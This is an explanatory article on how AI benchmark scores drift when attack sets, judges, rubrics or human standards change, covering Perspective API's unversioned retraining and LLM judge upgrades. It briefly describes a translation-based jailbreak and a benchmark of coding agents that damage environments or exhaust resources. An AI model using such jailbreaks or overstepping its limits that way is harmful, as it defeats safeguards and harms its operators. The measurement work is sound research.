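# Keeping AI evaluation benchmarks valid over time: calibrating, versioning and cross-checking judges

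## What a benchmark score depends on, and how each part can change

An AI benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems with each other or with their own earlier versions. Older benchmarks mostly used questions with short answers that a program could mark against a key. Many newer ones test responses that have no key, such as an essay, a long conversation or the refusal of a dangerous request. A judge has to score these responses. It may be a word list, a trained classifier, a set of software tests or another large language model (an LLM judge). This year's score can be compared with last year's only if the score still means the same thing, and a judged benchmark doesn't guarantee that.

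Suppose a company tests its chatbot every spring and autumn with a few thousand harmful requests, many of which use tricks to get past the chatbot's refusals. A judge marks each reply as a success or a failure for the attacker, and the share of successes is the attack success rate (ASR). The ASR is 30% in spring and 22% in autumn. The chatbot may have become safer, but other things may also have changed over the summer, and the company can't tell from the two figures which of them did.

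### The parts behind the number

That 30% depends on the attack set, the tested system and its settings, the judge model, the rubric and the human standard. Any one of these can change while the others stay the same.

The attack set is the collection of test prompts, together with the procedures that produce them. Adding new tricks, dropping stale ones or cleaning up bad prompts shifts the attack success rate (ASR) even if the model stays the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had classified as forbidden political activity. Complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model has no reason to refuse the harmless prompts, so removing them would probably lower the ASR.

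The attack set also includes the number of tries per request. A common kind of ASR counts a request as a success if any attempt on it works, so a request with a 1% chance of working on one try has a 98% chance of counting as a success after 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack drew 392 replies per request and scored 89%, while the other drew one reply per request and scored 31%.

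The tested system includes the trained model, the operator's hidden instructions, the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each reply. In the same study, the researchers put 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, under 49 different configurations. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Changing the temperature may therefore leave a score unchanged or shift it a great deal, depending on how many tries the benchmark allows.

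Swapping the judge can change a score more than either. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. A keyword judge, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, found 144 successes out of 150, while an LLM judge found 4. Many replies neither refused nor helped. Of 50 replies from one model that the researchers reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English. The study's records leave some doubt about exactly which replies each judge received, but that could hardly explain a gap of 93 percentage points. Running both judges on the same saved responses avoids this doubt, and later judges can score those responses too.

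An LLM judge's scores also depend on its prompt, its decoding settings, the parser that extracts a verdict from its text and the rule for combining several verdicts (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*). In one of that paper's experiments, an unreadable first-round verdict counted by default as a vote for answer A, and the logs did not record how often this happened. Judge drift is any change in how the judge scores identical answers, whatever its cause. It can happen without the benchmark's owner choosing it. A company can retrain or retire a closed model at any time, which makes later comparisons invalid or impossible (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*).

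A score also depends on the rubric, the written scoring instructions that the judge or a human annotator follows. If the rubric measures the wrong thing, a capable judge cannot correct for it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to count the falsehoods that AI agents asserted while working in teams. Its judge looked for contradictions instead, so an agent that reported a teammate's mistake could be marked as hallucinating. The labels of three other capable judges reproduced the error when scored in the original way. The error affected one arm of the experiment more than the other, so it biased the comparison, whereas random mistakes would only have added noise.

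The last part, the human standard, is what people mean by "harmful" or "successful". It changes when a company rewrites its policy or a new group of annotators reads the old policy differently. It can also change when researchers reuse each other's labels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) traces how later studies used the "fluency" ratings in SummEval, a widely used set of human ratings of summaries. The original annotators rated five summaries side by side on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies of LLM judges scored summaries singly or in pairs, on scales that ran to 3, 10 or 100, and some gave their own definition of fluency or none, but all of them measured their judges against the same human ratings.

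### How a judge's mistakes move the score

A false positive is an attack that the judge marks as a success but people mark as a failure, and a false negative is the reverse. The false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that the judge marks as successes. The false-negative rate is the share of successful attacks that it marks as failures, and the true-positive rate is the share that it marks as successes.

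Back to the chatbot. Suppose a patient team of people reads every reply from both seasons and finds that the attacks really worked on 20% of requests in spring and on 20% in autumn. The chatbot did not change. In both seasons the judge catches 90% of the real successes. In spring, though, it also raises a false alarm on 15% of the failed attacks, and by autumn, perhaps because the vendor has updated the model underneath, on only 5%. For every 100 requests the count runs like this:

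| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge catches (90% of 20) | 18 | 18 |
| Failed attacks that the judge marks as successes (15%, then 5%, of 80) | 12 | 4 |
| Reported successes | 30 | 22 |

The whole drop from 30% to 22% comes from the change of judge. The new judge is better, and 22% is nearer the truth than 30% was. Nobody made a mistake in autumn, but it would be wrong to call the difference between the two figures progress.

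The table is one instance of a general formula, which Chouldechova and colleagues set out for attack success rates:

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. If the spring judge had still been in use, a reported rate of 22% would mean a true rate of a little over 9%. So the same two published figures are consistent with a chatbot that has not changed and with one on which attacks work less than half as often as before. If the true rate had instead risen to 25% by autumn, the new judge would have reported about 26%, and the chatbot would still have looked safer than in spring even though it had become less safe.

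*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) also uses this formula to show that a judge with constant error rates multiplies every true difference by TPR minus FPR. For the spring judge that factor is 0.75, so a reported fall of 8 points would mean a true fall of nearly 11. Anyone who knows the two rates can reverse the formula to correct the score, but measuring them takes human labels.

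Freezing the judge is not enough, because its error rates also depend on the answers it grades. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time. The judge grades about 80% of each system's replies correctly, but it reports an attack success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because its mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly misses on the second. The paper also cites an earlier study in which two different judges frequently marked the distinctive safe responses of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. The same problem can arise between two versions of one chatbot if the newer version's answers lead an unchanged judge to make different mistakes.

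### Why 90% agreement can mean very different things

The company can test its judge by having people label a sample of replies and counting how often the judge agrees with them. The raw percentage overstates how good the judge is when one label is much more common than the other. On the invented benchmark, a judge that marked every attack as a failure would agree with people 80% of the time but miss every successful attack.

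Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy. It measures agreement between two raters after subtracting what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement p_o is the share of answers on which the two raters match. The chance agreement p_e is the product of the two raters' shares of positive ratings plus the product of their shares of negative ratings, as the medical-statistics paper *Beyond kappa* explains. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the value expected from two unrelated raters.

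Suppose the judge and a human rater agree on 90 of 100 answers in each of two samples. In the first sample, they agree on 5 positives and 85 negatives, and they disagree on 5 answers in each direction. Each rater has marked 10 answers positive and 90 negative, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. In the second sample, they agree on 45 positives and 45 negatives, again with 5 disagreements in each direction. Each rater has marked half the answers positive, so chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

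Part of that gap fairly reflects the judge's performance. In the sample with few positives, the judge caught 5 of the 10 successes the human found, compared with 45 of 50 in the balanced sample. Missing half of the successes is a serious fault that the 90% figure doesn't show.

Kappa also changes with the share of positive answers, even when the judge stays the same. The judge in the balanced sample catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives. If only 10 of 100 answers are positive, its raw agreement is still 90%, but its kappa falls to 0.59. If 1 answer in 100 is positive, kappa is about 0.14. Over the years a benchmark runs, a chatbot that becomes safer will produce fewer positives, which will lower the kappa of an unchanged judge.

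Kappa reveals little about a judge when the violation it is looking for is very rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared LLM judges with human annotators on several kinds of violation. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, reached a kappa of 0.85 on improper file reading, but −0.01 on damage to the computing environment and −0.02 on exhausting resources. The paper attributes the negative values largely to rarity, since the agents hardly ever did either thing. If the judge and the human each flag one answer in 100, but not the same one, they agree 98% of the time and kappa is still −0.01. Values like these therefore don't mean that the judge is worse than chance, but there are too few examples to tell whether it can spot such violations.

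Doctors encountered this problem before AI researchers did. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes it for two evaluators sorting subjects when nearly all of them belong in one category. For the same reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), an AI safety paper, reports both raw and chance-corrected agreement. Either figure can mislead when reported without the share of positives.

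Collot and colleagues argue that kappa is the wrong tool for choosing a judge. In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 labelled answers are violations. Judge A catches 76% of them and wrongly flags about 15% of the other answers. Judge B catches 57% and wrongly flags about 8%. B has higher raw accuracy (90% to 85%) and also higher kappa (0.42 to 0.38, calculated here from the same counts). Yet A preserves 61% of a true difference between two models and B only 49%, so A is better at detecting whether a model has improved. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives caught and the share of negatives correctly passed, because it does not depend on how common positives are. Their argument treats the human labels as the truth, which is questionable for something as contested as harm. Still, the two error rates are more useful for tracking a score over time than any single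 measure of agreement.

### How LLM judges got their reputation

Human rating is slow and expensive, whereas a language model can mark thousands of answers quickly. The study that made this use of models respectable, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), relied on raw agreement. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six chatbots, and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. On the first part of each question, with ties left out, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%.

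The same study recorded faults in LLM judges that later work has kept returning to. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Two of the three judges nearly always preferred an answer padded with a reworded copy of its own list. The researchers acknowledged that they had largely neglected safety. They also warned that scores given to single answers would probably fluctuate more than head-to-head comparisons if the judge model changed. This is relevant to attack success rates, which consist entirely of verdicts on single answers.

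A broader test by Bavaresco and colleagues gave less favourable results. They ran 11 language models on 20 collections of human judgements, and the best average kappa on yes-or-no and other categorical questions was 0.28. Scores varied widely. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on one test of instruction-following but −0.24 on one set of safety ratings of conversations, and toxicity and safety were among the weakest areas overall. Individual human raters also did poorly on those conversations, matching the pooled human verdict with a kappa of only 0.27. The researchers advise validating a judge against human labels for the particular task before using it.

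Those models are now old, and newer judges do better on questions that have a right answer. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgements. On a set of questions with objectively correct answers, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.31 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.88. On the human preferences from the 2023 study, all 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51, although their raw agreement was around 80% to 85%. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for that gap, cannot account for all of it, because with three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa near 0.78. The raw figures also leave out the answers that people had called ties, which probably explains much of the rest.

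### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it scores the same answer again, and valid if its verdicts match what people mean by the quality it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues treat random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity. Reliability is much easier to test because it needs no human labels, but people can easily mistake a good result for proof that the judge works.

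A judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with human raters. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, the other for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340, and the more consistent judge scored answers 23 points too high on average. The humans agreed closely with one another, so noisy labels don't explain the low correlations. These were weak judges scoring the output of a very small model, so the numbers should not be applied to today's best systems.

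Norman and colleagues ran a stronger test of the same point. Among the judges they tested for consistency, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest score for repeating its own verdicts, 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges, which is compatible with high consistency because a judge can favor the same position every time. When the researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, which should make the two positions win equally often, one position won about 69% of the time.

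A judge can also be steady under irrelevant changes without being valid. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the style. Others were small but, according to human annotators, should have altered the verdict, such as stretching a result about one river basin to cover all basins. With the judges set to a comparable level of steadiness, verdicts held under the stylistic edits 94.5% of the time but changed under the edits that mattered only 31.9% of the time. A judge with those rates would miss most of the changes a benchmark is meant to detect while passing every consistency check. The study covers only overstated scientific claims, though, and judges of harmful content may do better or worse.

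Researchers usually measure a judge's reliability over a short period. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests within five weeks in March and April 2026, and they caution that providers update hosted models, sometimes silently. A judge that gives a reply the same score every time in April may score it differently in October. Scoring April's answers again in October would reveal the change, while repeating the test only within October would not. This is why evaluators keep an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers with fixed human labels.

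## Perspective API: a toxicity scorer that was retrained without version numbers

Perspective API is a free online service that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, released it in 2017 to help websites moderate their comment sections, and researchers later adopted it as the usual way to measure toxicity in language model output. Jigsaw retrained it over the years without numbering the versions, so nobody outside the company could tell which version had produced a given score. As of 6 December 2026 the service is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day.

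### How a comment filter became the standard judge

Perspective gives a short text a score between 0 and 1, which is the classifier's confidence that the text is toxic. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Because the score doesn't measure severity, a text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily more toxic than one that scores 0.5. Researchers use a cut-off, commonly 0.5, to label texts as toxic or non-toxic.

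Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) brought Perspective into language-model testing with their benchmark *RealToxicityPrompts*. They collected sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them with Perspective, took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale and cut each sentence in half. The model receives the first half and writes 25 continuations, which Perspective scores. One measure, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Another is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation counts as toxic. Perspective's scores therefore determined which sentences were selected, which prompts were labelled toxic and how the models were graded.

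When the researchers checked Perspective against their own judgement, they agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The samples were small, but they suggest that Perspective was weaker on machine-written text, which it was now being used to score.

Other researchers adopted the method quickly. Google used it to test its own large model in *GLaM* (2021), and *Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of chatbots, called Perspective the de facto standard in several fields. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for Perspective's success. The API was free, answered in a tenth of a second, covered 18 languages and had better documentation than most commercial services. Once the main benchmarks relied on it, anyone comparing new results with old ones had to use it too.

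### The same texts, scored again

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the classifier, since slurs and coded insults change and early versions made embarrassing mistakes. It announced some updates in an online group, but warned there that it could not announce them all and that scores might change without notice. Users could not call an older version.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts sentences with the API in February 2023. The previously published scores dated from before September 2020. They report 49% fewer toxic prompts, although their published counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

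Many of the largest changes were clearly corrections. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for the opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Several of the prompts whose scores rose most contained swear words buried in longer compounds, which the old version had missed. As with the invented chatbot in the previous section, the judge seems to have improved while the tested text stayed the same. But the researchers collected no new human labels, so they can't show whether the newer version was more accurate overall.

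Anyone comparing models across those years could easily have mistaken the change for progress. According to Pozzobon's (2023) separate summary of the study, the expected maximum toxicity of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on toxic prompts was 0.75 when the benchmark came out and 0.62 when the team rescored the same saved continuations. A new model that scored 0.62 in 2023 would have looked safer than GPT-3 to anyone who copied the old figure from the original paper.

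Copying old scores also caused a less obvious error. Researchers often scored new continuations with the current Perspective API but kept the published labels for the prompts. The "toxic" group therefore still contained harmless lines about IoT products, which rarely lead a model to write anything offensive. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, measured toxicity rose again, especially in the toxic group, so the common practice had made models look less toxic than consistent scoring would have.

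### How a ranking can change when no text does

Retraining changed the order of models in HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford benchmark that adds new models as they appear. HELM scored each model's output once and kept the result, so retraining affected only the scores of models added afterward. Suppose two models write equally toxic text, HELM adds one in November and the other in March, and Jigsaw makes the classifier more lenient in between. The November model will rank as more toxic until someone rescores it.

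In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of all 37 models then in HELM, which had launched only about six months earlier. On the benchmark's main toxicity measure, the share of outputs that count as toxic, 13 models' scores changed and 24 models changed rank. At least 11 models therefore changed rank only because other models' scores changed. Among OpenAI's models, text-curie-001 went from 0.107 to 0.090 and rose from 35th place to 23rd, while text-davinci-002 stayed at 0.101 but fell from 31st to 34th.

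A change of less than two percentage points caused the 12-place jump, because the models in that part of the table were so close together. The least toxic models hardly moved. The old table would still have been safe for choosing between the best and worst models, but not between neighbours in the lower half.

Retraining can also affect models unequally when all their scores have the same date. If an update stops the classifier from flagging technical jargon, a model that writes a lot of jargon gains more than one that doesn't. Adding a fixed correction to old scores won't repair them, because error rates depend on the text being graded, as Chouldechova and colleagues described.

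Later studies dealt with the problem in different ways. *Get more for less* (2024) rechecked some RealToxicityPrompts examples in September 2023, found large discrepancies and added a second classifier. *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (2024) published the dates of its scores, which were August 2023 to February 2024 for Reddit and before 2018 for Wikipedia. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used Perspective only to compare political parties within the same period. Its Perspective scores showed no rise over time, which the study attributes to retraining and to poor coverage of languages other than English. That explanation may be right, but readers can't easily check it without version records.

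### The survey of 241 papers

Hartmann and colleagues examined how widely research had depended on Perspective because the service was due to close. They searched three databases, found 768 records and assessed the full text of 397 papers. Of these, 229 used or studied Perspective, and tracing citations added 12 more. The first author sorted all 241 by hand, and a language model used as a cross-check agreed on the type of use in 80% of cases. Perspective served as a baseline for other classifiers in 83 papers, graded language models in 61, measured online discussion in 50 and filtered training text in 29. The other 18 papers were critiques of the service.

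The survey describes several kinds of harm, mostly by drawing on earlier studies. Some researchers used the toxicity score to measure things nobody had validated it for. When it was tested against human labels for political incivility in congressional tweets, no cut-off gave an F1 above 0.33. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of uncivil tweets caught with the share of flagged tweets that really are uncivil.) Other results could no longer be compared or reproduced, as the rescoring had shown. Perspective was also biased. It gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, and it overrated the toxicity of African American English. Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were, so outsiders can't tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts caused these biases. The survey shows how widely researchers relied on Perspective, but it doesn't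 estimate how many of the 241 papers reached a wrong conclusion.

Its most worrying finding concerns papers and projects that used Perspective scores to label training examples, to remove "toxic" documents from a model's training text, and then to grade the finished model. Suppose Perspective wrongly flags harmless sentences in some dialect. The filter removes them, the model seldom writes in that dialect, and the model gets a better toxicity score because of the mistake, which can't be detected from any of the numbers the process produces.

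In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) tested how far such gains could be trusted. They trained models on web text after removing documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. They also filtered the models' output, deliberately using a different classifier. Together, the two filters cut the share of toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation from 87% to 8%.

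Human raters confirmed that the filtered models were less toxic, but they often disagreed with the high scores that remained. This is expected from the formula in the previous section, because false positives make up most of what a judge flags when real toxicity is close to zero. The filtered models had also become worse at producing text about marginalised groups and in their dialects, a loss that a toxicity score cannot measure.

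### Rescoring, freezing or maintaining

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring everything with the same version, which requires a working service and saved text. Their own study could include only work whose outputs were available, and they advise treating all other old scores as out of date. Rescoring could only bring old results up to the current version, because nobody could go back to the classifier of 2020. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication that still relied on Perspective, stored every generated text and raw response. After 31 December, researchers will still be able to inspect its results but not repeat the scoring. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests after February 2026 and offers no help with migration.

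Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, and they published the scores. Researchers can run a future classifier on the same texts to see where it differs from Perspective, but they cannot use the archive to score a new model's output. Perspective reports no version number, so the archive records only the time of each query, and a retraining during those three months might go unnoticed.

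Switching to another classifier starts a new series of scores. On a set of tweets, *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective and Detoxify, an open model, and 0.72 between Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. On another 10,000 texts, *Get more for less* found a correlation of only 0.60 between Perspective and OpenAI's service. Detoxify probably agrees more closely with Perspective because its makers trained it on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it also inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's service is free, but its single "latest" model may change at any time, so researchers who switch to it will have the same problem they had with Perspective.

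A frozen open model avoids hidden updates. *Whispering Experts* (2024) replaced Perspective with a fixed classifier for this reason, and anyone with the same weights can repeat its scoring. But the language that a frozen judge grades keeps changing. For example, "gammon", which used to mean only ham, has become a political insult.

How much this matters is hard to establish. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and reports that most were worse at detecting hateful posts from later years. The F1 of one open model, mT0-large, fell from 0.50 to 0.38. But F1 also falls when hateful posts become rarer, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. The published scores of a model that labelled every post harmless imply that the hateful share of the sample dropped from about 50% to about 29%. That drop alone would have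 lowered mT0-large's F1 to about 0.38, even if its error rates had stayed at their 2017 level.

A second experiment in the same study gives better evidence. The researchers compared each of 341 sentences with a copy in which a newly coined term replaced an ordinary word without changing the meaning. The verdict should have stayed the same, but 6 of the 20 models changed it more than 10% of the time. Perspective changed its verdict in 2.9% of cases and had the highest F1 of all, 0.71. An open classifier from the RoBERTa family came fairly close, changing its verdict in 3.5% of cases with an F1 of 0.65, so a fixed model does not necessarily fail as soon as new terms appear.

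That result is a point in favour of a maintained commercial service. Retraining also removed errors that a frozen copy would have repeated for years. Jigsaw published evidence of its own classifier's bias, including high toxicity scores for the sentence "I am a gay man", and ran a public competition with about two million comments to encourage research on such problems. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective outperformed academic hate-speech models in realistic tests, though its absolute performance was poor. They also acknowledge that its flaws are well known partly because Jigsaw was more open than its competitors. Retraining was right for moderators, who need the best current verdict, but researchers also needed the old versions, which Jigsaw could have numbered and kept available for a time.

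### A judge that the field would own

Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to build and govern such tools themselves. They want every result tied to a citable version of the tool, and a clear statement of what the tool measures and where it stops being valid. Its scores should account for who is speaking and to whom, and reflect how much people agree. Its accuracy should be reported separately for each language. The tool should also be open source and independent of both vendors and the models it grades, with public weights, training data and annotation rules. Affected communities should help define toxicity, and outside auditors should check the tool continuously. Funding should come from several institutions, so that the service can continue if one withdraws.

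They find no existing classifier that offers both proper versioning and a well-defined measure. The governance has precedents, however. Dynabench, a testing platform that began inside Meta, moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing. As a first step, they propose a permanent working group under three scholarly associations.

The proposal has no budget, and its authors admit that grants usually run out before the need for maintenance does. It also conflicts with itself on privacy, since a judge that considers speakers and targets has to handle more personal data about them. Shared ownership would still require a choice between freezing and updating, but it would let researchers keep an old version running beside the new one and see what had changed. They could still do this for Perspective if Jigsaw released its past models, as Hartmann and colleagues have asked.

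## Replacing an LLM judge with its next version

Unlike Perspective's users, researchers who judge answers with an open-weight language model, which anyone can download, can run the old version beside the new one. Zhang and Yang (2026) did this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* to test what happens when an evaluation pipeline replaces only its judge with the next release. Two of the three new judges in the main experiment were more lenient on average, contrary to a common expectation that newer judges are harsher, and one of those two almost no longer distinguished good work from bad.

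### The experiment

The October 2026 experiment covered three pairs of open models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 from Alibaba, Gemma 3 and 4 from Google, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2 from Mistral. The Qwen and Mistral models stayed the same size, while Gemma grew from 27 to 31 billion parameters.

Each judge scored research proposals adapted from machine-learning conference submissions of 2022 to 2026. The 348 proposals came with human reviewers' soundness ratings and lists of verified flaws. Forty-eight served as anchors, of which 12 were clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. Most results compare these anchors with a pool of 220 other proposals (300 for Mistral), which the researchers sampled without regard to flaws.

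Zhang and Yang preregistered the study. Before each of six stages, they locked the prompts, settings and analysis code, so they could not choose a flattering analysis after seeing that stage's scores. They made 14,882 calls to the judges, including 1,236 to commercial models they added later. Shifts are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. For Qwen, 0.3 SD is about half a point.

### Origin, order and resolution

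Zhang and Yang describe a judge with a simple formula:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z lists the judge's assessments of a proposal on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, and b is a constant added to every total. The function g turns the total into the published score, and a higher total never gets a lower score.

A new version can differ in any of these parts. If only b changes, every total shifts by the same amount and the proposals stay in the same order. This is a change of origin, and a formula can correct it by converting old scores to the new scale. If the weights change, some proposals move ahead of others. This is a change of order, which requires scoring the old items again with the new judge. If g becomes nearly flat, very different totals get the same score. The judge has then lost resolution and is unsuitable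 for that task.

No formula can fix the mismatch when the new judge ranks items in a different order from the old one. In an invented example with four proposals, the old judge counts soundness double and the new judge counts novelty double.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score (2 × soundness + novelty) | New score (soundness + 2 × novelty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
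| C | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The average is 6 under both judges, so checking only the average would reveal no problem. But a funder with money for two proposals would pick A and B under the old judge and B and D under the new one. No formula applied to the old scores can reproduce the new ones, because it would have to turn 7 into 5 for A and into 8 for B. The best it can do is turn every 7 into 6.5 and every 5 into 5.5, which leaves all four proposals 1.5 points away from their new scores.

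Adding decimals to the old scores could separate A from B, but it wouldn't solve the problem. Any formula that gives higher results for higher old scores keeps A above D, while the new judge puts D above A. The old total doesn't show how much of it came from novelty. Zhang and Yang prove more generally that if the items are varied enough and the new weights are not a multiple of the old ones, some pairs must change order, and no formula that consistently rises or falls with the old score can reproduce the new scores.

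A new judge that gave all four proposals a 6 would also average 6, but converting its scores would be useless because they would contain no information about which proposal is better.

The formula is a simplification, and nobody can observe the weights directly. The researchers infer the type of change from patterns in the scores.

### What the three upgrades did

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
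|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchors | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.65 SD more lenient |
| Shift on the pool | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter, not clearly different from zero | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| Separation of clean from flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Pairs of proposals tied under the new judge | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Share of the top-30% selection that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

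Qwen comes closest to a constant shift in scores between versions. It became more lenient by almost the same amount on the anchors and the pool, and also got better at separating clean proposals from flawed ones.

Gemma's average score on the pool shifted little because larger shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest. It was also the best of the six judges, with a rank correlation of 0.59 between its scores and the reviewers' soundness ratings, against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. So the upgrade that improved the judge most also made its old scores hard to use, much as Perspective's retraining corrected errors but invalidated comparisons.

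Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. A software fault seems unlikely, because every reply was readable and the written reasons were specific to each proposal. The model went wrong in turning its reading of a proposal into a score. When asked only to list flaws, it found more in flawed anchors than in clean ones (8.75 against 8.0 on average), whereas the old version had found slightly fewer in the flawed ones.

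Changing the temperature made no difference. Rewording the scoring instructions without changing their meaning helped somewhat, cutting the share of anchor scores at the most common value from about 90% to between 50% and 73%. The same two Mistral versions also scored 48 pieces of Python code, half of which had a planted bug. On code, the new version was 0.79 SD more lenient than the old one, but its scores didn't collapse, with only 31% at the most common value. Checking the new judge only on code would therefore not have revealed the problem with proposals.

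Part of the turnover in the last row of the table would occur without the upgrade, because a judge run at a temperature above zero doesn't give exactly the same scores each time. When each version of Qwen scored the pool twice, 24% of the top-30% selection changed with the old version and 29% with the new one. Zhang and Yang estimate that the version change added about 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

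These estimates are based on total turnover of 34% to 52% across the three upgrades, but the range in the table is 37% to 59%. Ties may explain the difference. Because 93% of proposals got the same score, the tie-breaking rule determines most of Mistral's top 30%. The 59% is good evidence that the selection had become arbitrary, but its exact size means little.

The researchers also tried to convert old scores into new ones. A straight-line formula fitted on 24 anchors overshot for Qwen. For Gemma, it made a tiny average gap more than 13 times as large, partly because the old Gemma had scored all its anchors between 6 and 8. Fitting the formula on 40 or more proposals from the pool worked better for Qwen, typically removing about three quarters or more of the average shift. But even a formula fitted on the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation between individual proposals for either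 judge. Conversion can therefore make Qwen's averages comparable across the upgrade, but it can't predict what score the new judge would have given a particular proposal.

### Whether the new judge just knew more

A newer model might score differently because it has information that the older one lacks. If so, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang gave the Qwen and Gemma judges identical packets of neutral facts about each proposal, such as which datasets it would use. A model from another family wrote the packets. For a placebo comparison, the judges also scored each proposal with a packet of general statements about the research area that revealed nothing about the proposal itself.

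Over 128 proposals, the real facts narrowed the gap between versions by 0.06 SD, which could be chance. The data rule out an effect of 0.143 SD or more. The placebos narrowed the gap by 0.11 to 0.17 SD. Any small effect the packets had seems to have come from the extra text itself, and without the placebos the researchers might have credited the facts.

Zhang and Yang also tried "defect certificates", short lists of flaws drawn from the human reviews, with certificates from other proposals as placebos. An exploratory comparison suggested that the real certificates helped. They then preregistered a repeat on Mistral and found no effect, although the test was small enough to miss a moderate one. The placebos lowered the old Qwen's score for clean proposals by 0.95 points, but the new Qwen's by only 0.30.

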